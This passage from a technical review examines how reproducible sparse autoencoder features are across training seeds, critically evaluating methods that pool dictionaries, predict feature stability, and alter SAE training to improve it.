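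However, the most important features aren't always the most stable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers language models in which a single direction accounts for at least 93% of the variance in the activations. In TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs trained on these models, the 50 most important features recurred across seeds 7 to 53 percentage points less often than the dictionary as a whole. (BatchTopK limits the number of active latents per batch instead of per token.) Neither of the two Gemma models showed this reversal. Paulo and Belrose found a milder version on Pythia-160M. Most latents found in only one run fired rarely, but a significant number fired more often than the average latent found in all nine. Filtering by recurrence would remove these frequently firing latents.

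### From many dictionaries to one

Gerasimov and colleagues build the new SAE as follows:

1. Collect the features of all the source SAEs and go through them in order, starting with those of the first SAE.
2. Add a feature to the pool only if its cosine similarity to every feature already there is below 0.7.
3. Estimate the reappearance probability of each pooled feature from the source SAEs.
4. Keep the 16,384 features with the highest estimates as the decoder of a new SAE.
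5. Tune the new SAE on about two million tokens.

They don't say how they initialized the new encoder. They could have copied each latent's encoder weights from the run it came from, or pointed each encoder direction along its feature, as many TopK SAEs do at the start of training. Neither initialization would be quite right, because latents from different runs have never competed to be among the 64 active on a token. The tuning presumably corrects this, although it uses only two million tokens, 0.2% of what a source SAE trained on.

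Step 2 keeps one version of each feature instead of averaging the copies, and the result depends on the order in which features are processed. The cosine threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 45.6 degrees. Suppose three features lie in a plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. If the one at 0 degrees comes first, the pool keeps it and the one at 80 but drops the one at 40. If the one at 40 degrees comes first, the pool keeps only that one.

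A small example shows the gain from ranking features by how often they recur. Suppose each SAE has 16 latents. Ten features appear in every run, eight others each appear in half of the runs, and 100 others each appear in one run out of 50. The average run then has 10 + 4 + 2 = 16 features, with an average reappearance probability of (10 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.02)/16 = 0.75, as on GPT-2. The 16 top-ranked features from a large pool are the ten universal ones and six of the eight that appear in half of the runs, which raises the average to 0.81. Ranking removes the one-in-50 features, but six of the 16 selected features still have only a 50% chance of appearing in a new run.

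Real SAEs have the same limit. If each distinct feature has its own probability of appearing in a run, these probabilities must add up to the run's 16,384 latents. Stable features fill 52% of a run, so there are only about 8,600 to 9,000 of them. Nearly half of the new dictionary must therefore come from features below the stable cut-off. In the one case that Gerasimov and colleagues show in detail, the selected features had probabilities as low as about 0.3.

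They tried pools of up to 96 SAEs and found that a modest number is enough for most of the selected features to have a high probability of recurring. They don't name a minimum, but four runs gave a selection concentrated on features that recur. With four runs, each feature's probability is estimated from three comparisons, so the estimate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A feature with a true probability of 0.3 would have no match 34% of the time. Four runs can therefore remove most one-off features but can't rank the features in the middle of the list well. Even with ten runs, the standard error for a feature with a true probability of 0.3 is about 0.15.

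### Reconstruction and task scores

After tuning, the SAE built from the most probable features explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE given the same extra tuning. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that greater stability needn't lower reconstruction quality, at least for dictionaries pooled from several runs. They stress that this doesn't show a single training run could achieve both stability and good reconstruction.

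In one control, an SAE built from the 16,384 least probable features reconstructed activations worse than one that started from random weights and trained on the same two million tokens. So one-off features are a worse starting point than random directions, perhaps because they leave much of the activation space uncovered. A second control drew features from the pool at random, regardless of probability. The paper describes the result inconsistently, as somewhat worse than the most probable features in one place and as essentially equal to the baseline in another.

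Either result is possible, because the random control should get weaker as the pool grows. In the 16-latent example, a pool from four runs has about 25 distinct features, and a random draw of 16 includes about six of the ten universal ones. A pool from 96 runs has about 104, most of them one-off, and a random draw of 16 includes only one or two universal ones. If the random control did as well as the ranked selection, most of the reconstruction quality would come from tuning.

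On *SAEBench*, the suite of practical tests, the constructed SAE did about as well as a standard one:

| Test | Standard SAE | Most probable features |
|---|---|---|
| Concept detection with one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Interpretability of explanations | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Bias removal, 20 latents deleted | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 20 latents deleted | 0.107 | 0.090 |

Gerasimov and colleagues give no uncertainties for these scores. The gain of 0.017 on concept detection and the loss of 0.017 on probe perturbation are both too small to distinguish from noise, judging by the noise levels in Chanin's audit. The interpretability gain is more believable, since recurring features already have better explanation scores.

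None of the scores collapses as those of averaged ensembles did on probe perturbation. Removing near-duplicates before building the dictionary leaves each latent at full strength, so deleting 20 latents deletes 20 whole features.

### The region that unstable features share

An unstable feature may be noise, or it may be one of many possible ways to describe a real part of the activations, like the slanted direction that could replace north in the two-dimensional example. Gerasimov and colleagues favour the second explanation for many unstable features, because those from different runs lie in much the same subspace.

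They first measured how many dimensions each group of features fills. They arrange the features as the columns of a matrix, compute its singular values (the amounts by which the matrix stretches space along its main directions), and divide them by their sum to get shares $q_k$. The effective rank is

$$\text{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k\right).$$

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while two with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.4. For groups of equal size, the stable features had an effective rank of about 620, or 81% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and the unstable features had an effective rank of about 500, or 65%.

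They then took the main directions of one run's unstable features and measured what share of the squared length of another run's unstable features lies within them. This share was nearly as large as for the first run's own features. But the unstable subspace is large, and a random 500-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space contains 65% of a vector's squared length on average. A large overlap is therefore unremarkable unless it also holds for a small number of main directions.

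Gerasimov and colleagues found clearer evidence by training a logistic regression to predict from a feature's direction alone whether it is unstable. The classifier reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.67 to 0.73, whereas calling every feature unstable would score below 0.2. It did almost as well on SAEs from other seeds. Unstable features therefore point in characteristic directions in every run, even though the individual features don't match.

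One experiment tested whether a shared subspace can cause instability, using artificial activations in 32 dimensions built from 100 known features. Of these, 80 point in general directions and 20 lie in a single plane. Each activation is the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds learned the 80 general features almost perfectly, while the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time.

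Freedom to choose directions within the plane can't fully explain a figure that low. A direction in a plane matches every direction within 45.6 degrees of it, about a quarter of the circle, so two SAEs that each spread 20 latents around the plane would nearly always match. Many of the learned latents must point partly out of the plane, perhaps because they mix in other features. Freedom to choose directions is a more natural explanation in a subspace with hundreds of dimensions, where two arbitrary directions are nearly perpendicular. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

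In the artificial data, the true features in the plane could still be partly recovered from the SAE's errors. The method selects activations on which exactly one unstable latent fires. If the SAE has coded everything else correctly, adding that latent's contribution back to the residual gives the true feature:

$$a - \hat a + c_j f_j \approx f_{\text{true}}.$$

Clustering these vectors and using the cluster centres as features brought the dictionary closer to the true one. However, clustering required knowing how many features to look for, and freezing the improved features while retraining the encoder didn't raise explained variance. Gerasimov and colleagues present the approach as a diagnostic, not as a training method.

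Lim and colleagues tested whether the shared subspace could also produce false matches. If it contains enough directions, a feature might pass the 0.7 threshold by chance because an unrelated feature in the other run lies nearby. They correlated the coefficients of matched latents. For stable features in the Pythia-70M SAEs, a latent's median correlation was 0.90 with its best match and at most 0.03 with its second-best match. The matches are therefore mostly genuine, at least in the sense that both latents detect the same tokens. The test doesn't cover unstable features, which have no matches to check.

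### What selection by recurrence keeps and loses

A match between detectors doesn't guarantee that two latents have the same effect when someone deletes them. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity of the two features, $\rho$ the cosine similarity of their coefficients across tokens, and $r$ the ratio of the sizes of those coefficients. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* gives the squared difference between the two latents' contributions, relative to the size of the first, as

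$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

With identical coefficients and a feature cosine of 0.7, the difference is 1 + 1 − 1.4 = 0.6. The best choice of $r$ lowers it only to 0.51, about twice the paper's limit of 0.25 for calling two deletions equivalent. Meeting that limit requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. In three experiments with image models, between 12% and 70% of pairs matched by direction passed when the researchers measured the effect on the model's output. To predict a pass from the directions alone, the paper requires a cosine of at least 0.96 between the features and 0.71 between the encoder directions. Reappearance at 0.7 is therefore a fairly weak standard for choosing features to edit a model with.

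Recurring features can also be wrong. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 512 latents on artificial data with 512 known features. Features that agreed better across two runs were usually closer to true features, with a correlation of 0.625. But about 5 to 15 latents in each SAE closely matched latents in the other run and resembled no true feature. Most of them rarely fired, so it would be sensible to also require a minimum firing rate when selecting features.

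Selection by recurrence also discards real features that few runs find. The court-citation latent from the seed experiment had a clear explanation but no counterpart in the second run. It may lie in the shared subspace, and tuning might recover something like it, but recurrence alone cannot distinguish it from a meaningless feature that appears in only one run. This is a serious loss for an inventory of everything a model represents, though it is the purpose of the method when the goal is a short list of features that others can reproduce.

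### Why tuning makes some features less stable

In the detailed GPT-2 example, none of the selected features had a reappearance probability near zero before tuning, but some did afterward. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as evidence that low-stability directions help reconstruction. The selection had removed most of the features that cover the shared unstable region, and the training loss does not reward recurrence. Tuning will therefore move a latent into this region whenever that lowers the error, and the latent will end up in one of the many directions available there.

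Part of the shift may simply be an effect of the 0.7 matching threshold. A feature whose matches have cosines of about 0.72 could lose them all by turning only about 1.6 degrees, which would bring the cosines below 0.7. Its reappearance probability would then drop sharply even though it still represents nearly the same thing. Measuring how far the affected features moved would distinguish the two explanations. Keeping the decoder fixed and tuning only the encoder would avoid the shift, but would worsen reconstruction by an unknown amount.

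### The missing test on separate sets of seeds

Gerasimov and colleagues estimate the probabilities from the same runs that supply the features, and they report no test on runs outside the pool. Ranking features by these estimates favours those that matched more often by chance. With four source runs, a feature with a true probability of 0.5 has a match in all three others one time in eight, and is then selected as universal. This bias is small with 96 runs, but the method is only practical with far fewer.

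The cleaner test is to build two dictionaries from separate sets of seeds and count how many features match after tuning. In the 16-latent example, each dictionary would contain the ten universal features and six of the eight that appear in half the runs. If the ranking among those eight is arbitrary, the dictionaries would share 4.5 of the six on average, so 91% of their features would match, compared with 75% for two ordinary runs. Pooling may therefore help more than the rise in average probability from 0.75 to 0.81 suggests.

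This test would need almost no new training on GPT-2, because the 96 existing SAEs could be split in half and only the brief tuning would have to be done twice. However, those SAEs all saw the data in the same order, which probably makes their features easier to match. A stricter version would train new SAEs and shuffle the data differently for the two sets.

### Predicting stability from one run

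The finished dictionary has 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token, so it takes no more resources to run, store or explain than a single SAE. Making it takes more compute because ten source runs need ten times as much SAE training as one, although they can share one pass of the language model over the data.

Predicting which features would recur takes less compute than training the other SAEs to find out. Lim and colleagues computed six statistics for every latent of one TopK SAE: how often it fires, how strongly it fires, how much the error rises without it, the size of its encoder weights, its encoder bias, and its neighbour crowding, which is its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They then trained a logistic regression to predict stability from these statistics, using labels from three seeds.

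On Pythia-70M the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.869, meaning it had an 86.9% chance of ranking a random stable feature above a random unstable one. Guessing would score 0.5, firing frequency alone scored 0.610, and crowding alone scored 0.816. The task was somewhat easier than it would be in practice, because Lim and colleagues left out features that had a match in only one of the two other runs and latents that fired fewer than 100 times on 1.31 million test tokens.

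The classifier still needs several seeds once, to label its training data, but it can then be reused on other models. Trained on Pythia-70M, it scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M and 0.819 on Pythia-410M, within 0.012 of the scores of classifiers trained on those models' own labels. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, until Lim and colleagues rescaled the six statistics to GPT-2's range, which raised the score to 0.772. It also transfers poorly between training lengths. When fitted to SAEs trained on 50 million tokens, it scored 0.697 on SAEs trained on a billion.

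Lim and colleagues found that crowded features were more stable. They had expected the opposite, since a crowded region should leave room for different choices of direction. The finding doesn't fit well with the account of instability as a free choice within a shared region, though the region on GPT-2 may be too large to be crowded. Crowding might instead mark the parts of activation space that every run has to cover in detail.

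A user can predict which features of an SAE to trust and remove the low-scoring latents, but this leaves a smaller dictionary. Pooling replaces the removed latents with features that the SAE lacks, taken from other runs.

### Changing how a single SAE trains

Much of the instability comes from the choice of SAE type, which costs nothing to change. These are Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2 at layer 7, all with 16,384 latents:

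| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several sparsity levels at once. JumpReLU seems to offer the best tradeoff here, since it cuts the unstable share by about two thirds and loses only 0.008 of explained variance at a slightly lower L0. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried giving more weight to errors in directions where the activations vary little, hypothesizing that unstable features lie there. This lowered the unstable share but greatly reduced explained variance.

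In some cases, adding a penalty on the coefficients makes features recur more often across seeds with almost no loss of reconstruction or sparsity. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes such a penalty for Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. On GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of the 50 most important features that recur across seeds from 11% to 98%. Unexplained variance fell from 0.157 to 0.146, while L0 rose from 56.8 to 59.9.

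Jedryszek and Crook penalise the weights instead, adding the following term to the loss of a TopK SAE:

$$\lambda_w\left(\|W_{enc}\|_2^2 + \|W_{dec}\|_2^2\right)$$

Every feature is fixed at length 1, so the decoder's part of the penalty is constant and the penalty acts only on the encoder. On Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of live features that pass the strict test for both encoder and decoder from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the latents died. In one comparison, 1,699 of 16,384 latents stayed live, so 35% is about 600 features, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty.

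Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they haven't tested this. Their starting point was also unusually unstable. Lim and colleagues, using no weight penalty on the same model and layer, found that 64% of features matched in both other runs, counting decoder directions only. Jedryszek and Crook's penalised SAEs reached about 50% on a similar measure.

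The penalty also seemed to make the features better for steering. Adding a feature to the activations changed the text in the expected direction in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and in 6.3% without it. These figures exclude features that had no valid explanation: 115 of the 300 sampled with the penalty, and none of those sampled without it. Counting those features as failures would lower the penalised SAE's rate to 8.0%.

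A different constraint makes features more stable while keeping nearly all latents alive, so a smaller dictionary can't be the only route to stability. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, require the encoder direction $w_i$ and the feature $f_i$ of each latent to satisfy $w_i \cdot f_i = 1$. If an activation is simply $s f_i$ and there are no biases, the encoder then returns exactly $s$. They enforce this by training a free vector $v_i$ and computing the encoder direction from it:

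$$w_i = v_i + \frac{1 - v_i\cdot f_i}{\|f_i\|^2}\, f_i$$

On Gemma 2-2B, TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents learned features that were more similar across seeds than those of ordinary SAEs throughout training. They also reconstructed better and needed no extra compute. In ordinary SAEs, the product $w_i \cdot f_i$ can be computed from the weights of a single SAE and indicates which features are likely to recur. It had a correlation of 0.65 with a feature's similarity to its best match in another SAE.

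Nelson and colleagues report lower reconstruction error and better stability from small changes to the TopK architecture and its training. *Beyond SAEs* replaces the encoder with an optimisation that finds the best sparse coefficients separately for each activation. Across four vision and language settings, this made dictionaries 17.6% more consistent between seeds than the average of six SAE types, though the optimisation takes more computation than one pass through an encoder. Archetypal SAEs also constrain a single run.

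### Training SAEs side by side

Marks and colleagues use several SAEs during training instead of comparing them afterwards. They train $J$ SAEs in parallel and add a penalty that is low when the dictionaries agree:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\binom{J}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - \text{MMCS}(W^{(i)}, W^{(j)})\right)$$

MMCS is the average, over the features of one SAE, of each feature's highest cosine similarity to any feature of the other SAE. If each SAE has two features, with best matches of 0.9 and 0.5, the MMCS is 0.7 and the penalty is $0.3\alpha$. The method also restarts an SAE from new random weights if too many of its latents stay inactive early in training, because runs with many inactive latents ended up with more false features that recur across runs.

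On the artificial data, SAEs trained this way recovered more of the true features. On GPT-2, Marks and colleagues trained five SAEs together on the output of the first feed-forward block, each with 3,072 latents and a different limit $k$ on how many may fire. The last column gives the change relative to the ordinary SAE:

| $k$ | Error, ordinary SAE | Error, with agreement penalty | Change in error |
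|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00160 | 0.00132 | −17.5% |
| 12 | 0.00135 | 0.00121 | −10.4% |
| 18 | 0.00122 | 0.00116 | −4.9% |
| 24 | 0.00112 | 0.00114 | +1.8% |
| 30 | 0.00105 | 0.00114 | +8.6% |

The paper's own figures range from a 21.21% improvement to a 7.89% loss, because it divides by the error of the penalised SAE instead of the ordinary one. The penalty helps the sparsest SAEs and hurts the densest, perhaps because it pulls all five toward a common dictionary that suits neither the sparsest nor the densest. The SAEs were also poorly trained by the standards of later work, on only two million tokens each. Replacing the block's output with their reconstructions raised GPT-2's prediction loss from 3.12 to between 9.4 and 10.8, so the results are weak evidence about well-trained SAEs.

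The method requires training at least two SAEs and comparing every pair of dictionaries at every step. With 16,384 latents and batches of 8,192 activations, comparing two dictionaries takes about twice as many multiplications as encoding the batch with one SAE. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the extra compute may be hard to justify for large models.

Training SAEs with an agreement penalty also removes the usual evidence that a feature is reproducible, which is that independent runs find it. Two SAEs trained to agree may share a feature that neither would have learned alone. Testing for this would require comparing the jointly trained SAEs with one trained separately from a new seed, and Marks and colleagues don't report that comparison for GPT-2.
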